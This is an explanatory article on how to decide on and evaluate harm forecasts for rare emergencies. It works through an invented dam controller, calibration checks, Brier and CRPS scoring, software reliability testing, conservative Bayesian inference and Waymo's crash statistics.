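# Acting on harm forecasts that cannot be checked in rare emergencies

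## What is a harm forecast, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A harm forecast is the probability that a specified harm will happen if someone takes, or does not take, a given action. For example, a dam might have a 0.5% chance of failing tonight if its flood gates stay shut. The forecast has to specify the period as well as the harm and the action, because a dam with a 0.5% chance of failing within a year is much safer than one with the same chance of failing tonight. Doctors, road crews and child-protection agencies have long used such forecasts, and an automated system may compute one and act on it before a person can review it. Testing a forecast requires past cases. A rare emergency is a dangerous situation with few or no past cases, so people or systems must decide quickly using a forecast they can barely test.

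In an invented example, an automated controller runs a dam's flood gates during a storm. It can open the gates and ruin the farmland below, a loss of 1 in arbitrary units, or leave them shut and risk the dam failing, a loss of 1,000. Its harm forecast for leaving them shut is 0.005. Opening the gates is an irreversible action because the farmland stays ruined even after they close again. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would bring a loss close to that of the harm itself.

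The controller can raise a false alarm, by opening the gates of a dam that would have held, or it can make a miss, by leaving them shut when the dam goes on to fail. Both terms come from checking weather forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, illustrates them using a made-up year of yes-or-no rain forecasts, with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 dry days correctly forecast as dry. The base rate is how often the event happens across all the cases, whatever the forecast, and here it is 105 wet days in 365, or 0.29. These forecasts were right on 83% of days. This accuracy is informative when nearly a third of days are wet, but for an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who never predicted it would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every occurrence.

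### How small a probability justifies acting

Meteorologists have a simple model for turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. Acting costs C whether or not the harm was coming. Not acting costs nothing if the harm stays away and L if it arrives. With a probability p of harm, the average cost of not acting is therefore p × L. Acting has the lower expected loss when C is less than p × L, which is the same as saying when

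p > C / L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. For the dam it is 1/1,000, or 0.001. The forecast of 0.005 is five times that, so the controller opens the gates. Whether it should have done so depends on the true chance of failure:

| True chance of failure | Expected loss, gates shut | Expected loss, gates open | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 1 | Open |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | Either |
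| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 | Leave shut |

If the true chance is 0.0005, the controller has ruined the farmland to avoid an expected loss half as large. Most people would call both 0.005 and 0.0005 "very unlikely", but the right decision is different for each.

The simple version of the model assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. In Richardson's general version, L is only the part of the loss that acting can prevent. If opening the gates would save only half of what a dam failure destroys, the threshold doubles to 0.002, and the controller still opens them. The model also assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average expense over many occasions. Someone who dreads the large loss out of proportion to its size in money will act at a lower probability, and Richardson thinks most users are probably like this.

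Richardson collects published estimates of C/L for real users of weather forecasts, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users decide often, and bad weather is common enough for them to notice when their forecasts are off. The dam's threshold is at least ten times lower than any of these ratios.

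Richardson specifies that C/L is the right threshold for reliable forecasts, meaning those in which events given a probability of p happen about a fraction p of the time. A medical example shows what can happen when forecasts are unreliable. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, using the records of 2 million British patients. The models were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, but one overestimated the risks. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the model whose estimates matched the outcomes. Almost half of the men it selected would therefore have been included because it overestimated their risk.

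### How forecasters check calibration

The overestimating model was not calibrated. A model is calibrated when its forecast probabilities match how often the events then happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe calibration by looking back over a series of forecasts. Among all the cases with a forecast of about 0.80, the event should have happened about 80% of the time.

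A single forecast is therefore neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. If the dam holds, that fits a 0.005 chance of failure and a 0.0005 chance about equally well. Even a perfect forecast of 0.005 will look like a false alarm 199 times in 200, so a ruined field below an intact dam is little evidence that the controller was wrong. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and there must be a basis for grouping them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) suggests the prediction method as a first link between individual predictions. It also describes how weather forecasters learned to group predictions by hand, sorting similar weather situations into categories of likelihood and then giving each category its own probability.

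The usual way to check calibration is to sort forecasts into bands by their stated probability, then compare the average forecast in each band with the share of cases in which the event happened. The arithmetic is the same for forecasts of success, as in a recent example. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, and to state that chance for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained.

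| Stated chance | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. The forecasts were still informative, because when a solved problem was compared with a failed one, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. That is useful for choosing which problem to try first. It would not be enough for the dam, because the decision to act depends on how a probability compares with a fixed threshold, and a forecast can rank nights perfectly from safest to most dangerous while every value is ten times too high. The study also does not test small probabilities, since the model discarded every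 problem to which it gave less than an even chance.

The last band in the table holds a single problem, so its share solved could only have been 0 or 1. Bands with so few cases are the main weakness of grouping and counting. Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, into 9, 10 and 11 equal bands and got three very different pictures of how well calibrated the forecasts were. Their algorithm draws the bands from the data instead, assuming that events do not become less frequent as the forecast rises. This removes the arbitrary choice of bands but cannot add cases, and many are needed. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not.

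### The Brier score

Grouping gives a picture. For comparing forecasters, people generally want a single number, and the most common is the one that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to the United States Weather Bureau. One takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it:

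- Forecast 0.8, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast 0.3, and it does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

The Brier score for the pair is the average, 0.065. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so his original version runs from 0 to 2.)

Brier was worried about forecasters who play the system by announcing something other than what they believe. His score gives them no reason to. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score works out as

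(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. On the geometry problems, the language model scored 0.351. A forecaster who always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and one who knew the base rate in advance and always answered 0.103 would have scored about 0.093.

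For the dam, with a true chance of 0.0005 and a forecast of 0.005, the first term of the same formula is 0.0045², or about 0.00002. The error is large enough to reverse the decision, but it barely changes the score. The meteorologists' working group warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. Forecasts of extremes need other kinds of scoring.

### What the dam controller lacks

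All these methods work best when there are hundreds of outcomes to check. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus scored AI systems on 297 questions, all of which resolved within about five months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer round, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

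The controller has few outcomes to learn from, and its own actions prevent it from observing some of them. A rain forecast can be checked because it doesn't affect whether it rains. But if the controller forecasts the risk that a dam will fail with its gates shut, and then opens them, nobody will find out whether the dam would have failed. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in American child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The useful forecast is the risk to a child if nobody investigates. If it is checked against outcomes for all the children, including those whose families were investigated, a good forecast will look too pessimistic in the cases where investigating helped.

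They estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases in which staff did not step in. This requires, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being left alone. A hotline might be able to meet that condition, but a controller that opens the gates whenever its forecast exceeds 0.001 cannot, because it never leaves them shut above that threshold.

### Calibrated on average, wrong in the emergency

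One might hope to get around the shortage by checking the controller's forecasts on ordinary days, of which there are plenty, and trusting it in the emergency on the strength of that record. The trouble is that calibration over a whole set of cases says very little about a small part of it. Suppose that a system has issued 10,000 harm forecasts, every one of them 0.01:

| Situation | Forecasts | Stated chance | Harms | Observed frequency |
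|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.008 |
| Emergency | 100 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, the forecast matches the overall frequency of harm exactly, but in the emergencies it was twenty times too low. If acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, the threshold for acting is 0.02, and the system will fail to act in all 100 emergencies when it should have acted in each. If there were only five emergencies instead of 100, the problem would be hard to see in the bottom row, because harm in every one would add only 0.0005 to the overall frequency.

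Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of calibration. The system in the table has mean calibration, because its average forecast equals the overall rate of harm. It also has moderate calibration, because harm happened at the stated rate among cases with the same forecast. It lacks strong calibration, which would require the forecast to be right for every combination of circumstances, a goal they consider utopian.

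A lender's forecasts can be calibrated for a disadvantaged group even if everyone in it is given the group's average chance of repaying a loan, which is unfair to its creditworthy members. To prevent this, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proves that an algorithm can learn forecasts that are approximately calibrated on a great many overlapping subgroups at once. But the guarantee covers only subgroups that make up at least a set share of the population, and rare emergencies are a tiny share.

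The subgroup must also be one that somebody could have picked out beforehand. If "emergency" means "a case that ended in disaster", then every forecast below 1 will look too low, including the perfect ones. This weakens some suggestive evidence from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), in which language models forecast measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962. Once told that the numbers described a communicable disease, the more capable models did better in the calm majority of seasons but still overcommitted in the most severe ones, and nobody knew which seasons those were until they were over.

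Weather records make for a cleaner test, because the temperature to beat is known in advance. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems over the world's land areas in 2022. A leading physics-based forecast with a standard statistical correction seemed well calibrated across all temperatures, but three days ahead, only 0.72 heat records occurred for each one expected from its forecasts. Without the correction, the same forecast erred in the opposite direction, with 1.48 records for each one expected. For two AI weather models, the ratio was between 0.94 and 0.97. So a forecast can be well calibrated for extremes, but good calibration overall is not enough to tell whether it is, or whether it errs towards false alarms or misses. The researchers could tell the systems apart because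 records that are rare in any one place are common enough across the world's land, whereas a single dam does not provide that many cases.

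## How much experience would it take to check a small probability?

Suppose that for its first few years the dam controller only gives advice, and the people running the dam ignore it. On each of 40 stormy nights, it forecasts a 0.005 chance that the dam will fail if the gates stay shut. They leave the gates shut, and the dam holds every time. Those 40 results are almost no help in deciding whether 0.005 was the right number.

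### The rule of three

If the true chance of failure on each such night is p, and the nights are independent, the chance that the dam holds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, an unbroken run would be a surprise. By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

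p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40 nights it gives an upper bound of 7.5%, or 7.2% without the approximation. The record is compatible with any failure rate up to about 7%, which is 14 times the controller's forecast. The dam would have to hold on 3,000 such nights to bring the bound down to the action threshold of 0.001.

The bound means that if p were higher than 7%, a run of 40 quiet nights would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 7%. To get a probability for p itself, one also needs a belief about p from before the first night.

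Choosing between two particular values is easier. The chance of 40 quiet nights is 0.98 if the true rate is 0.0005 and 0.82 if it is 0.005, so the record favours the lower rate by only 1.2 to 1. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about 660 quiet nights, or more than 130 years at five such storms a year. A single failure would cancel the evidence from about 510 quiet nights, because a failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate.

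### Testing for failures that almost never happen

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control nuclear reactors and aircraft. A reactor's protection system, like the dam controller, acts only in an emergency, so its reliability is expressed as a probability of failure per emergency. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 emergencies without a failure, and that 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000. (At 99%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.) Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, but only because they could simulate the emergencies.

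Civil airliners commonly have to meet a much stricter requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test for such reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed.

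| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

After all that time, the testers would have a single failure, from which they could estimate the rate only very roughly.

Testers can try to learn faster by using a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate after each repair and extends it. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. According to the curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. Littlewood raises another objection that applies even to modest requirements. These models mostly assume that repairs work, but a bad repair can make a program worse by any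 amount.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule, which combines a belief held before seeing the evidence (the prior) with the evidence to give a new belief (the posterior). If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion.

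The same formula gives the dam a 1/41 chance of failing on the night after the 40 quiet ones. That is about 0.024, nearly five times the controller's forecast of 0.005. If the forecast is sensible, the reasons for it must come from hydrology and engineering, because the record alone could not have produced it.

Such reasons are hard to make strong enough. If a firm's design method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next project only an 11/12 chance of success. Multiplying probabilities is more promising. If a main system and its backup each fail in 1 emergency in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in 1 in a million, and testers can check the two larger numbers. But experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a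 storm that threatens a dam's wall may also knock out its gauges.

Littlewood suggests pairing a complex main system with a backup so simple that engineers can hope to prove it faultless. If the main system fails in 1 emergency in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has a fault, the pair fails in at most 1 emergency in a million. This calculation assumes that a fault in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, but he finds that more plausible than assuming two complex programs fail independently.

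### How far would a car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

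Since real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when deaths do occur:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
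| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x, which falls to 0.2 when x is 96, and it takes 8.8 billion miles to see 96 deaths. Driving 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while 5 billion would give only a 50% chance. If the cars were just 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to be reasonably sure of noticing the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they need about one-seventieth as many miles.

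Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an exchange among safety engineers in which Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper, replied that RAND was asking what one could know before allowing that many cars on the road. Both are right, because a large fleet can collect the evidence, but the public bears the risk while it does so. A single dam has no comparable fleet from which to collect evidence.

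### The assumption that nothing changes

All these calculations assume that p stays fixed. For a car, that means the same software and the same mixture of roads, traffic and weather. For a dam, it means that the concrete does not age and the storms do not get worse. Chambers argues that a safety claim based on operating hours lapses whenever somebody changes a line of code or a parameter in a neural network. Littlewood similarly recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the repair.

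Strigini accepts that the assumption is normally false but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If there is too little evidence even when every mile counts, there will be even less when some of the miles were driven by an earlier version of the car. The calculation can therefore help reject excessive claims. It is less helpful for judging a system that has improved, since its early failures may make it look more dangerous than it now is.

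### Conservative Bayesian inference

People who put a car on the road have some reason to think it is safe, but RAND's method doesn't take such reasons into account. The usual Bayesian method does, but it requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. When failures are few, arbitrary details of that prior can determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of conservative Bayesian inference, a compromise in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

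In their main example, the assessor holds two partial beliefs about a car's fatality rate per mile:

- There is a 90% chance (θ = 0.9) that it meets the developers' goal of at most a hundredth of the human rate, or ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- It cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵, because even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst.

They have no view on how the other 10% is spread over the rates above ε. The claim to be tested is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, meaning its rate is no higher than p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

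The next step is to find the worst prior consistent with these beliefs. Theorem 1 shows that it puts all its probability on just two rates: θ on a good rate x₁, which meets the goal, and 1 − θ on a bad rate x₃. After k fatalities in n miles, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

L(x) measures how well a rate of x fits the driving record. To prove the theorem, Zhao and colleagues divide the possible rates into those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but satisfy the claim, and those that violate the claim. Within each range, they can move all the probability to a single rate without changing the result. Moving the middle range's probability to a rate that violates the claim only lowers the confidence, so the worst case needs just two rates. They then place each of these where it lowers the confidence most.

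If there have been no fatalities, a higher fatality rate always fits the record less well. The worst case among good rates is therefore the highest one allowed, ε. The worst case among bad rates is barely above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch.

The rest is arithmetic with odds. The assessor starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, and wants to reach 95%, or 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Over n fatality-free miles, the odds grow by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n), so

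n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, but it only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 10% would need 476 million miles. If the claim is at least as strict as the goal ε, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no reason to believe in anything better than ε.

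So the saving depends on how well the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the machine-learning driver with simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also say more research is needed on how to justify such strong beliefs.

The method helps less with the dam. Suppose its engineers are 90% confident that the true chance of failure is at most 0.0005, and want to be 95% confident that it is below the action threshold of 0.001. They would need about 1,500 quiet nights instead of 3,000. The 40 they have would raise their confidence from 90% to 90.2%.

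Zhao and colleagues also allow for updates to the car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million fatality-free miles to support the same claim. If the engineers are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. Zhao and colleagues advise against relying instead on a trend of improvement, such as falling disengagements (switches from automated to human driving), because the latest update may have broken the trend.

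### What one death does to the claim

Suppose the car has its first fatal crash at 69 million miles. A fatality is 100 times as likely at the human rate as at a hundredth of that rate. For someone who held the worst prior described above, the odds go from 19 to 1 in favour of the car to 100 to 19 against it, and confidence drops from 95% to 16%.

The guaranteed confidence drops much further, to about two in a million, because Theorem 1 uses the worst prior for the new record. In that prior, the good rate is the lowest one allowed, 10⁻¹⁵. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death is overwhelming evidence that the car is not that safe. To get back to 95%, the car would need to drive about 1.56 billion miles in total without a second death. By the classical method, one death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to only about 435 million.

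The 1.56 billion figure depends heavily on the lowest rate allowed, which nobody knows well. Raising that rate from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the total to about 920 million. It is also hard to imagine anyone believing that a car must be either practically perfect or worse than a human driver. The result protects against unjustified optimism, but it is not a good estimate of how dangerous the car is. Caution can also do harm because, as Kalra and Paddock point out, failing to recognise that automated cars are safer would prolong the risks from human drivers.

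### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. This is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, though Waymo's miles were not free of crashes. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most:

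| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is less than a sixth of 58, so luck does not plausibly explain the difference.

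Deaths are another matter. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. They are included among the three serious crashes, so there cannot be more than about three in its figures. Humanoid Liability, an incident tracker for lawyers, dates the first fatal collision involving one of the driverless cars to January 2025. The count is therefore probably between one and three:

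| Fatal crashes | 95% interval for the long-run average | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 0.23 to 3.2 |

RAND's human rate of 1.09 falls within all three intervals, though the comparison is rough because that rate counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways. If there was one fatal crash, then on this evidence alone, Waymo's rate could be anywhere from a hundredth of the human rate to nearly twice it. With no fatal crashes, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1.1, about the same as the human rate. With one fatal crash, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference and Zhao and colleagues' assumptions would ask for nearly six times as many miles.

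RAND's arithmetic has held up well. Hundreds of millions of miles have been enough to settle the comparison for injuries, but not for deaths. The injury data are still evidence about deaths, because a car that causes 95% fewer serious crashes probably causes fewer fatal ones. This assumes that Waymo's serious crashes are not much more likely to kill than those of human drivers, and three crashes are too few to check that assumption.

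With numbers this small, the definition of a fatal crash also matters. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August, after the period these figures cover. Counting that one crash could double the apparent rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure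 of 82%.

The agreement is reassuring about the analysis but not the raw data, since both comparisons depend on companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. IIHS's president said the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The human benchmarks are also averages that include drunk and tired drivers. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and makes no adjustment for the time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow.

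Waymo's system has not stayed the same either. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so it added more than a third of the total in the first half of 2026. It pools data from different software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but under Littlewood's rule the count would start again with each release.

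### A low crash rate is not a calibrated forecast

Even if the fatality rate were known exactly, it would not show whether the cars' harm forecasts are right in an emergency. A crash rate combines how often a car gets into emergencies with how often these end badly. Two invented cars can have the same one for very different reasons:

| | Emergencies per million miles | Share ending in a serious crash | Serious crashes per million miles |
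|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Car B | 0.02 | 50% | 0.01 |

Suppose both cars forecast a 1% chance of a serious crash in every emergency, given what they are about to do. Car A's forecasts are calibrated. Car B's are fifty times too low, but it drives so cautiously that it rarely needs them. A passenger would be equally safe in either car on an ordinary day, but in an emergency Car B may carry on when it should have swerved.

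Crash rates are even less informative about false alarms. A car that overestimates danger may brake unnecessarily or block a road, but usually nobody is hurt. If it swerves because it calculated a high probability of a collision, nobody learns whether the collision would have happened, as with the dam once the gates are open.

Checking the forecasts directly would require the probabilities the cars computed and a record of what happened next. Neither Waymo's published figures nor the IIHS study includes those probabilities. With both, the rule of three would apply again, but n would be the number of emergencies instead of miles. It would take about 600 emergencies without harm to show that the chance of harm in each was no higher than 0.005, and the published data do not include the number of emergencies in the 271.3 million miles.

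## Can forecasts of extreme events be scored?

Even with a full record of emergencies and forecasts, someone would have to decide which forecasts to grade. Most people look only at the disasters and ask who predicted them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this favours bad forecasters, because anyone who always predicts disaster will have predicted every disaster that happened. An honest forecaster, who usually gives disaster a low probability, will look incompetent when one happens.

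In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. The earthquake alone could not show that their advice was wrong, because a disaster follows even an accurate forecast of 1 in 1,000 about once in every 1,000 cases.

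### Grading only the disasters

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated observations. Each is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance and a random part that nobody can. The perfect forecaster predicts the knowable part. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and always predicts it. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every prediction, a large shift since the observations have a standard deviation of 1.

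| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all the cases, the extremist scores ten times worse than the perfect forecaster, but it scores best on the extreme cases. This happens only when the random part is large enough; if nearly everything were predictable, the perfect forecaster would score best on the extreme cases too.

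Real data can produce equally odd results. Lerch and colleagues compared four models that forecast American inflation between 1985 and 2011. When they graded the models only on the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than inflation in the current quarter.

### Giving disasters extra weight

A less crude idea is to grade every case but multiply the score by a larger weight when disaster strikes. Suppose the true chance that the dam fails is 0.005, and an examiner multiplies the Brier score by 100 whenever it does. The expected score for a forecast of p is then

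100 × 0.005 × (1 − p)² + 0.995 × p².

The honest forecast of 0.005 gets 0.495. A forecast of 0.334 gets 0.333, which is better because lower scores are better. In general, if the true chance is q and the weight is w, the best forecast is

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

This equals q only when w is 1, so the weighted score is not proper. As w grows, the best forecast approaches 1, which is also the best forecast when only disasters are scored.

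A controller trained with this score would open the gates far too readily, because its forecast would pass the action threshold of 1 in 1,000 when the true chance was only about 1 in 100,000. The examiner may have added the weight because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but the action threshold already reflects that, so the weight counts it a second time.

### Weights that keep a score proper

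It is possible to emphasise extremes without this problem if the weight depends on a level chosen in advance instead of on the outcome. The usual method starts from the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which grades a forecast of a quantity such as the water level. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the water stays at or below level z, and y is the level it reaches, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

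where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the water stayed at or below z and 0 if it did not. This amounts to taking the Brier score at every level and adding them up. The threshold-weighted version adds up only the levels above a chosen threshold. Quiet nights still count, so a forecaster who keeps predicting floods pays for it. In the simulation, this score puts the extremist last, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But the unconditional forecaster gets 0.019, so the score hardly distinguishes someone who knows a good deal from someone who knows nothing about the case at hand.

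The threshold-weighted score is also misleading when no observation exceeds the threshold, because the forecast that gives extremes the lowest probability then scores best, whatever their true probability. Over the dam's 40 quiet nights, a forecast of 0.0005 scores better than one of 0.005, and a forecast of zero scores better than both. Lerch and colleagues saw this in samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme values are relatively common. As they raised the threshold, a forecast whose tail was too light won their tests more often. They found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

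### A wrong tail can score almost perfectly

More data would help with empty samples, but no amount of data would remove a second limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The result requires only that the allowed forecasts include a distribution with a heavier tail.

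The proof works by mixing in a tiny share of the heavier tail. Suppose that storms raise the water behind the dam by 1 metre on average, following an exponential distribution, and that the dam fails if the water rises more than 10 metres. The true chance of failure is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, so the gates should stay shut. Now take a much wilder forecast, in which the average rise is 10 metres, and blend a share λ of it into the true one. The expected CRPS of the blend is 0.5 + 3.68λ²:

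| Share of the wilder forecast (λ) | Forecast chance of failure | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 0.000045 | 0.50000 |
| 0.3% | 0.0011 | 0.50003 |
| 1% | 0.0037 | 0.50037 |

Both blends score within 0.1% of the best possible score, but they put the chance of failure above the action threshold, so the controller would ruin the farmland unnecessarily.

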